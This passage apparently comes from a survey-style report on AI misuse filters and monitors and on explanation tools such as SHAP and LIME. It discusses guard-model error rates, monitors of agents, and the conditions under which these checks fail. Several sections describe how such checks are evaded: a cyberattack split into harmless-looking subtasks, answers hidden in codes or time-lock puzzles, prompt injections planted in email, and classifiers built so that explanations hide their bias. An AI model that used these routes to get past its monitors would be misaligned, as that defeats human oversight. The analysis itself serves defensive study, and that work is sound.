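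Google has also deployed probes on some versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied filters that read only the request, and found that simple probes failed on very long ones. A probe that averaged its score over the whole input missed 99.1% of attacks in long inputs, because a few harmful lines hardly changed an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their preferred design averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which reduced the miss rate to 3.0%. Taking a maximum can also flag harmless text, since a longer input gives the probe more chances to score high by accident. One alternative design wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long requests.

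Their best results came from combining a probe with a general-purpose language model. The system allows requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends the rest to the language model. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combination had a lower measured error than either check alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using the language model on every request. However, the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

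Probes may be especially useful to people who run open-weight models, since they can read the models' internal states. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that took less than a millisecond to run. Its scores on two public test sets were close to those of filters hundreds of times larger. The researchers took the larger filters' scores from other papers and did not test whether the probe could withstand jailbreaks.

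### How much do Anthropic's tests prove?

The red-teaming rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier was no harder to break than the separate classifiers, and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random across the 921,000 queries, two or fewer would fall among the exchange classifier's queries about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the production version gives about 15%. Its single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, higher than the 0.019 that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the oldest system. The later designs are probably stronger, since reading both sides of the exchange should help, but the counts alone do not establish this.

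The tests also changed between versions. The filters protected different models, and for the last two versions Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave red-teamers sample questions and grading criteria, which improved their submissions. This may have made the later tests harder to withstand, in which case the filters improved more than the counts show.

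A more serious problem is that the bounty programme can miss attacks that experts find. Its participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version has had about a third as many queries, so the failure to find a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that none exists.

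These are the strongest published results for any filter, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built the filters, paid the red-teamers and designed the grading. Requests about these weapons are also relatively easy to filter, because few ordinary users need detailed help with them. Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to separate from legitimate work. In Google's tests, the preferred probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

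### Openly available filters

A company without its own safety team can download a filter, often called a guard model. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety tests for reasoning models, lists guards trained on as few as 10,500 examples (Google's ShieldGemma) and as many as 2.8 million (YuFeng-XGuard). Most come with a fixed policy, but YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard let users define their own risk categories, which would help a company whose rules differ from the guard developer's.

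Researchers usually compare filters by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A filter with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false positive rate has an F1 of about 94% if half the test items are harmful, but only 79% if 5% are. Scores from test sets full of harmful text are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic.

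*RealGuard* (2026) and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) each introduce a new guard and compare it with existing ones, as Yu and colleagues do for SentGuard. The table gives the existing guards' average F1 scores, in percent, for detecting harmful answers.

| Guard | *RealGuard* | Yu and colleagues | *HaloGuard 2.0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 81.3 | 88.5 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 77.9 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
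| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Not listed | Not listed | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 65.1 | 81.9 | Not listed |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 64.4 | 80.6 | Not listed |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | Not listed | Not listed | 65.6 |

Qwen3Guard comes first in each column, but this is less impressive than it looks because the papers share many public test sets, and *HaloGuard 2.0* takes its Qwen3Guard and WildGuard scores from Qwen3Guard's own developers. The Meta guards show that a newer, larger version is not necessarily better.

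A filter's performance also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats borderline text as harmful, and a loose mode, which lets it through. In *RealGuard*, strict mode scored 70.9% on a test set called SafeRLHF, compared with 63.4% for loose mode. Loose mode did slightly better on XSTest, which was designed to expose excessive caution.

High scores on public tests may not carry over to new requests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on requests only, not on models' answers. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on public prompts and only 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suspects that the guard models had seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts were also nearly all harmful and often deliberately subtle, so part of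 the drop may be due to their difficulty.

The Llama Guard models in the same test allowed 97% to 99% of harmless requests but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between its results on public and new prompts, at 6.5 percentage points, but it was also one of two guards that sometimes answered a harmful request with harmful content instead of a verdict.

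## What do output filters miss?

Even an accurate filter makes many errors on a service as large as a commercial chatbot. Most of its alarms are also false, because very few users ask for dangerous help.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
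|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | About 50,000 | About 99,949,000 | 99,999,000 |

The filter stops 950 harmful answers and misses 50, but it also flags roughly 50,000 harmless exchanges, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. Catching 99% of the harmful answers instead of 95% would hardly change this. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000, compared with one in 2,000 now, if half of its flags were to be correct.

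F1 scores can hide this problem, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) instead reports how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. Even that limit would allow 10 million false alarms in 100 million harmless conversations.

A developer might still reasonably block answers automatically when only 2% of flags are correct. Each false alarm denies a user one answer, and one of the 950 correct flags might prevent a serious attack. Heavier penalties are harder to justify. If each flag came from a different user, closing every flagged account would shut out about 53 innocent people for each guilty one.

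Human review would reduce these mistakes, but at five minutes per flag, the example would require about 4,200 hours of reading. If the 100 million exchanges were one day's traffic, the developer would need about 530 full-time reviewers.

A second automatic check could shorten the queue. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see about 900 harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones. But missed harmful exchanges would rise from 50 to about 98. The calculation assumes that the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, but two filters trained on similar examples often do.

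Monitors sometimes flag harm that the model has already prevented. Pramod and colleagues tested records in which an AI agent refuses a harmful request at the point where it would have started to carry it out. With most of the underlying models, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. These flags don't stop any harm, but they may help identify a user who keeps trying.

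### Who bears the false alarms?

An average false positive rate is a poor guide to how often a filter wrongly flags people whose work resembles misuse. Anthropic's production filter flags about one exchange in 2,000, but most of the exchanges it screens have nothing to do with weapons. SecureBio's repeated biology test is more informative about biologists: one Anthropic model still left about 43% of the harmless questions unanswered after it improved in early November 2026. Some of these refusals may have come from the model's training rather than a filter.

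Text alone does not show how somebody will use it. This is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email, and also of the material that biologists and security researchers request. A filter that checks only the text will either block it for researchers or let it through to attackers.

This kind of miss is hard to measure. Most test sets give each text a single label, but the right label for an explanation of how a virus spreads might depend on whether the reader is a vaccine researcher. So a filter can score well on such a test without being able to tell legitimate users from dangerous ones.

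### Harms outside the policy

A filter may also miss a harm because its developer never listed it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that Meta's Llama Guard has 14 fixed categories of harm and Google's ShieldGemma has six. A company using Llama Guard can switch off a category, but changing the structure of the list requires retraining.

Piao and colleagues tested how image filters handle a change of policy by labelling the same 62 pairs of images under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Existing filters did well under the policy they had learned but far worse under unfamiliar ones, and some had lost part of their general ability to follow instructions. The strictest policy forbids pictures of people kissing, so the test partly measures how well filters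 apply unusual rules, but a company that adds a rule after an incident also needs a filter that can apply rules it hasn't learned.

Training a filter on more written policies helps somewhat. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that this raised a small filter's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test whose policies came from the same domain as the training policies, but brought only minor gains on two other tests. The filter seems to have learned more about that domain without getting much better at applying rules in general.

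### A harmful whole made of harmless parts

A filter that judges each request separately can approve every part of a harmful project. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had split a cyberattack into subtasks for its coding tool, Claude Code. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites this case as a reason for its test of 253 harmful jobs, which divide into six parts on average. Leading closed models usually refused the whole jobs but rarely refused the parts.

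Three guard models, shown each part alone, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues designed the parts to be harmless by themselves and used the guards to check that they were, so this figure is not an ordinary miss rate. The labels were arguably correct, but this check did not test whether the guards would flag the parts when combined.

Monitors do better when they can read the whole conversation. Pramod and colleagues built records of agents completing such divided jobs and tested several monitors based on Google's Gemma 4. At a 10% false alarm rate, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful records, while one that read everything up to that point caught 96%. An automated system wrote the conversations, so results on real traffic may differ.

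Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first alarm came at the right time, after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had finished the job. The best of the main monitors managed this in only half of cases. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Early alarms can still prevent the harm, but they interrupt the agent while its work may look innocent. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, only one came before the conversation contained anything harmful. The timing scores therefore suggest that disruption would be a bigger problem with such monitors than lateness.

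### Agent actions that look ordinary

Filters designed for chat scan for harmful language, but an AI agent can do harm with commands that look like routine office work. Deleting a folder may be tidying up or sabotage, depending on whose folder it is and what the user asked for.

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models could recognise when an agent had behaved unsafely. The researchers ran an agent on dangerous computer tasks, using a different underlying model each time, and Llama Guard 3 missed almost all of the runs that ended in unsafe behaviour. They then trained guards, including a version of Llama Guard, on records of agents at work, and these caught most of the unsafe runs.

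| Model running the agent | Unsafe runs caught by Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe runs caught by the retrained version | Safe runs wrongly flagged by the retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6% | 92.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 82.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 90.6% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.1% | 90.8% | 19% |

Feng and colleagues do not list false positive rates in their main results, so those in the last column are calculated from their other figures. These rates are far too high for automatic blocking, and they make the retrained guard's high catch rate much less impressive. However, they are based on only 19 to 76 safe runs per model. Those runs were probably dangerous tasks in which the agent behaved well, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms.

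Chat filters can also miss prompt injections, in which somebody plants an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys it. These filters mostly check whether the user's request is harmful, which doesn't help when the request is innocent. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard that separately checks whether the request is harmful, whether the agent's next action is connected to an outsider's attack, and whether the action itself is safe.

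This probably explains some uneven results. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 77.3% and zero on two tests of individual agent actions, and the zero means it caught no unsafe actions. In Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation could not handle prompt injections without wrongly flagging at least 63% of harmless records. When told to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of the injections with no more than 10% false alarms.

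Zheng and colleagues trained their own guard to check each action before the agent takes it. Some training examples came in pairs that were identical up to one decision, after which the agent behaved safely in one version and unsafely in the other, to separate the risky decision from its context. Other examples showed the same tools used harmlessly, so that the guard would not simply learn to distrust certain tools. In two simulated environments, the guard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's average score on its legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points. This is a much better trade-off than the one in the table, but some attacks still succeeded.

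### Pictures and languages

Dedicated safety filters for images can do worse than general-purpose models. On UnsafeBench, a public set of harmful and harmless images, Piao and colleagues list overall scores of 22.7 out of 100 for Llama Guard and 47.3 for Google's ShieldGemma 2, compared with 56.5 for GLM-4V, a general-purpose model that reads images. ShieldGemma 2 also did much better on some subjects than others, scoring 72.9 on sexual images but only 15 on self-harm. Piao and colleagues' own filter scored 72.2 overall, but they took the other systems' results from earlier papers.

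Harm that depends on both a picture and its caption is even harder to catch, because each may be harmless alone. Park and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such combinations from the internal states of Qwen3.5. It gave them an average 81% probability of being harmful in this way, and 82% when the researchers removed the pictures. The probe had apparently learned to rely on the text, so its good accuracy was misleading. It was not a working filter, but a filter that relied on the text in the same way would miss cases where the harm depends on the picture.

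An average miss rate can hide a filter's weakness in one language. If a filter misses 50% of harmful answers in a language that accounts for 2% of all harmful answers, and 5% in every other language, its overall miss rate is only 5.9%. Anthropic translated its synthetic training examples to reduce such weaknesses, but translated English may not resemble what native speakers write. A developer would need to report results for each language to show that the translations worked.

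### Filters that the user can remove

Output filters miss everything when the person running the model leaves them out. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot based on an open-weight model has good reasons to keep its filter, but somebody who downloads the same model to cause harm can run it without one.

The consequences of a miss depend on what the model can do without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates this by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require similar knowledge. In both model families studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the gap between the versions with and without safeguards widened as the models got larger. These safeguards were trained into the models, not applied as separate filters, and two families are too few to establish a general pattern. But the result suggests that removing safeguards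 matters more as models become more capable, which is one reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data instead of relying on safeguards.

Unfiltered models also make filters on closed models less effective. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who has both a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them. The strong model's filter may then check only the innocent-looking part of the attacker's project.

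### Is there a limit that no filter can pass?

Two theoretical papers argue that some misses are unavoidable, however well a filter is trained.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, first consider models that write programs. Rice's theorem implies that no filter can correctly decide, for every program a model might write, whether the program would behave in a forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. Antivirus software is useful despite having the same theoretical limit.

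Their main argument is about answers of limited length, so it does not need unlimited memory:

1. A sufficiently capable model can put its answer into any reversible code that a user specifies.
2. If the user can decode the result, a forbidden answer is just as harmful in code as in plain language.
3. For any innocent text, there is some code in which it stands for a forbidden answer.
4. A filter that sees only the text cannot know which code, if any, the user has in mind.
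5. Therefore, a filter that must stop every forbidden answer in every code has to block everything.

The argument assumes that the model accurately follows instructions for encoding its answer and that the filter sees only that answer, but it does not assume that the filter is weaker than the model. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result does not apply to filters that also use the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The argument also sets an impossible standard by treating any text that could be a coded forbidden answer as if it were one. A practical filter only has to estimate how likely a text is to be one.

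Glukhov and colleagues argue that any filter that judges outputs separately, however good, is vulnerable to an attacker who divides a harmful project into parts. But the attacker has to know which parts to request and how to combine them, which may require much of the expertise the model was supposed to supply.

The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters on requests and does assume a weaker filter. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who does not know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder each time.

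For example, let n be 77, r be 2 and t be 10. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16, without the ten squarings. In a real puzzle the primes are enormous and t is very large, so the shortcut saves a lot of time.

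Ball and colleagues consider a harmful request locked in a puzzle that is disguised as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but the filter does not. They prove that if such puzzles exist, then for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

This theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would take a lot of compute, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure that the filter itself was safe. An activation probe might avoid the theorem with less compute, because the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover slower, more powerful filters, but in those the model uses a cryptographic key to cooperate with the attacker.

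Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, as long as it can't run long enough to break the cryptography. The theorem assumes that the harm is hidden in the answer so that neither the model nor the filter can detect it in time. As an informal example of harm that is hard to recognise, they describe a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

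These theorems show that some models would defeat filters, but they don't show that today's models do. Ball and colleagues built the models in their proofs to defeat filters, and they admit that the behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, as in 2016, when a thief exploited a flaw in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything. The theorems don't estimate how often practical filters fail, though, so a developer choosing between two filters will learn more from their measured error rates.

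### How can developers reduce the misses?

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring as well as filters. Reviewing all of an account's requests together could help detect projects divided across several requests and identify false alarms. In the opening example, a harmless user with 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1 in 50,000, so an account with several flags deserves much more suspicion than one with a single flag.

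A filter's errors will not be independent for every user, because a virologist may set it off every day for the same innocent reason. A person should therefore examine the requests before closing the account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* found that defences which track a user's requests over time "show promise" against misuse that single-request filters miss. But Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker may use several accounts or several companies' models, in which case no single account contains the whole project.

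An identity check could confirm that the virologist works for a recognised laboratory, so that the developer could give her answers it withholds from anonymous users. This would supply some of the context missing from the text and let the developer refuse fewer legitimate requests while keeping a strict filter for everyone else. However, a laboratory employee can misuse this access, and an outsider can steal an employee's account. Developers also do not always have the information they need about their users, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed.

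The main response to harms that the policy does not name is to update the filter quickly. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter that covers more than 80 detailed types of risk and lets operators change the rules for new risks or local requirements. Feng and colleagues have automated more of the process with a system that searches recent research for new threats, turns them into tasks for an agent, and trains a guard on records of what the agent does. The system then uses the guard's errors on a separate set of these records to determine what it generates next.

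Developers can update a filter soon after somebody publishes a new threat, but not before anyone has noticed it. They also have to check that the new version doesn't refuse more harmless requests than the old one. On a service with 100 million exchanges, raising the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% would add 50,000 false alarms.

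## Do explanations of single decisions reveal a model's faults?

An output filter checks for harms that somebody has listed, but an explanation tool could in principle expose an unanticipated fault by showing that a model made its decision for a bad reason. Most research concerns models that sort or score things, such as loan applications and X-rays. The usual tool is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the decision.

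### How the scores are calculated

Suppose a bank's model predicts the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. For an applicant with a low income and high debt, it predicts 70%. The explanation of her score depends on what the model would predict with only some of this information.

| Information about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Low income only | 20% |
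| High debt only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a model's prediction starts at 10% and rises to 70% once income and debt have both been added. If income comes first, it adds 10 points and debt then adds 50. If debt comes first, it adds 20 points and income then adds 40. The average is 25 points for income and 35 for debt, which together account for the rise from 10% to 70%.

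The general formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a joint prize among players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those inputs come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive scoring method that meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample. Many programs also assume that the inputs are independent, even though inputs such as income and debt are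 related.

LIME takes a different approach, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe as fitting a simple model around one case. The program makes altered copies of the case, gets the original model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the case. It then looks for the simple model g with the smallest weighted error,

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

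where f(z) is the original model's prediction for copy z and π(z) is the copy's weight. A limit on the number of inputs in g keeps the explanation short.

For the loan applicant, the copies might have typical values in place of her low income, her high debt or both. If the predictions match the table and each replacement halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives 30 points to low income and 40 to high debt. It estimates her risk at about 67% instead of 70%, because no linear model fits all four rows exactly.

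Her debt therefore scores 35 with SHAP and 40 with LIME. If she paid it off, her predicted risk would fall by 50 points, from 70% to 20%. Both scores are correct by their own definitions, but neither measures this drop, which is what she is most likely to ask about.

### A classifier that read the headers

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault in a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanations of its decisions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Without the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often. The accuracy test missed the problem because the test posts came from the same collection as the training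 posts and had the same quirks.

In other experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could pick the classifier that would work better on new data, and could also greatly improve a bad classifier by changing which features it used.

The newsgroup classifier's fault was easy to spot because LIME could list the suspicious words, and anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. LIME's explanations cannot express some other faults. For images, LIME scores patches of the image, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches could explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

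### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Explanations of image classifiers often use a saliency map, a copy of the image that highlights the pixels that mattered to the decision. A program that only traces outlines would also highlight a bird in a photo, so a map that highlights the bird can look convincing without explaining the classifier's decision.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Full randomisation erases everything the network learned, so a useful explanation should then look very different. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, did change, as did those from GradCAM. But maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation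 and Guided GradCAM, barely changed, and they looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model.

Maps from a third method, Integrated Gradients, can easily mislead someone who judges them by eye. Their positive and negative scores stopped correlating with the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began, yet the outline of the bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. An analyst could still have mistaken some of the resulting maps for legitimate explanations.

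Later work qualifies these findings for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to randomisation. Developers would therefore benefit from running the test on their own task before trusting a method.

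Passing such a test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. In an example from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky is nearly identical to the map of evidence that the same photograph shows a flute. Both maps indicate which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

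### A false cue that nobody suspects

The newsgroup example also does not show whether explanations work when the false cue is less obvious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on one of three false cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers counted a model as faulty if, when they added the cue to other images, it assigned more than 85% of them to the class associated with that cue.

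When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, feature attributions highlighted it. The blur was much harder to detect, even when they knew about it. Someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without it, where no attribution can highlight it. On such images, the methods gave no conclusive sign that the model relied on the tag or the stripes. The methods also raised false alarms, because they tended to highlight the tag even when the model did not rely on it.

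In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation, and one group received a warning about possible false cues.

| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning | Sound model, no warning |
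|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants clearly rejected a faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept that the user names in advance. But the table shows that even without a warning, people who saw feature attributions or concept scores gave the faulty model a median of 3 and the sound one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which might be useful if it led them to investigate further.

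*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some methods may be effective. Both results suggest that a developer should look at explanations for varied images, since an explanation can reveal a cue only if the image contains it.

### Explanations that hide a bias

A developer looking for faults in its own model wants the explanation to be right, but a company that has to satisfy a regulator may not. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, yet both tools produced innocent-looking explanations for them. They used three public datasets, including records of 6,172 Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.

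| Dataset | Real basis of the decision | Cases where LIME ranked an innocent input first | Cases where SHAP did not rank the real basis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Racial makeup of the area | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. In another version of the experiment, the rate in the last column fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. Deceiving SHAP also made the classifiers less consistently biased. They agreed with the openly biased versions on 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset, while those that fooled LIME agreed on all of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of deception.

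Comparing the classifiers' decisions for each race or gender would have exposed the bias more simply, without any explanation tool, because the decisions were still discriminatory. The experiment is a strong argument against certifying a model based on its explanations, but it does not show that such a bias is hard to find.

### What can the scores establish?

The loan applicant wanted to know what would happen if her debt changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately complex models, SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably show the effect of such a change. The theorem covers any method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, and when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score must depend only on its own effect. Lundberg and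 Lee present the first property as an advantage of SHAP.

The proof uses the fact that these scores depend partly on the model's predictions for cases far from the applicant's. A flexible model can behave in any chosen way near her case and still produce any chosen score if its predictions elsewhere are adjusted. Her debt could therefore get the same score in two models, even though paying some of it off would lower her predicted risk in one and raise it in the other.

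Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide whether a model responds to an input:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of flagging a model that responds to the input, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing one that does not. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. If a test has at least an 80% chance of catching any model that uses a hospital's watermark, it must also have at least an 80% chance of wrongly flagging some model that ignores the watermark.

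These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods might do better on real models. So the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attribution scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

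Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. A bank can rerun the application with less debt and see whether the decision changes. This takes many queries when there are many inputs. They estimate that checking a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000, under an assumption about how quickly the output can change. But the result comes with a guarantee that the attribution scores lack.

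*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies another problem, which affects explanations that rank correlated inputs by importance. Suppose an applicant's income and credit rating usually rise together. A bank might train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other on the rating. If the ranking is faithful to each model, it will change when retraining replaces one with the other, but if it stays the same, it will be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two inputs unranked. A computer has checked the proof, but this doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice.

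### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can improve decisions by persuading people to accept good advice, but it is a safety check only if it helps them reject bad advice. Recent experiments mostly test explanations written in sentences, so they give only indirect evidence about attribution scores.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. For an AI system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, these figures imply that people would follow about four more correct answers with explanations, but would accept about 12 of the 20 wrong ones with or without explanations.

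*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in how often people followed wrong advice, yet participants rated the explanations as more helpful than having none. The experiment's statistics imply that it had 208 participants. Companies that judge their explanations by asking users whether they like them may not learn whether the explanations help users reject wrong advice.

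People often misjudge when to switch to an AI system's answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) analysed 3,544 cases in which people could switch. They did so 48% of the time when the system was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Experience with AI did not help them accept good corrections. When they were wrong and the system was right, experienced people switched 47.1% of the time and inexperienced people 51.0%.

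Some kinds of explanation do more to help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers trace a chatbot's claim back to the underlying analysis. Readers judged correct claims more accurate with citations than without, and incorrect claims less accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations that gave reasons both for and against an answer did best. Users rated 72.4% of them helpful, and for the responses rated helpful, users had the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of trusting wrong answers.

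*Show me the evidence* (2026) may help explain the difference. Earlier fact-checking studies found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. In this study, explanations that quoted the relevant evidence did not make people rely more on wrong advice than no explanation did. Quoted evidence gives readers something to check, but as the study acknowledges, it can also mislead them if the system picks only the evidence that supports its answer.

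### Should high-stakes models be simple enough to read?

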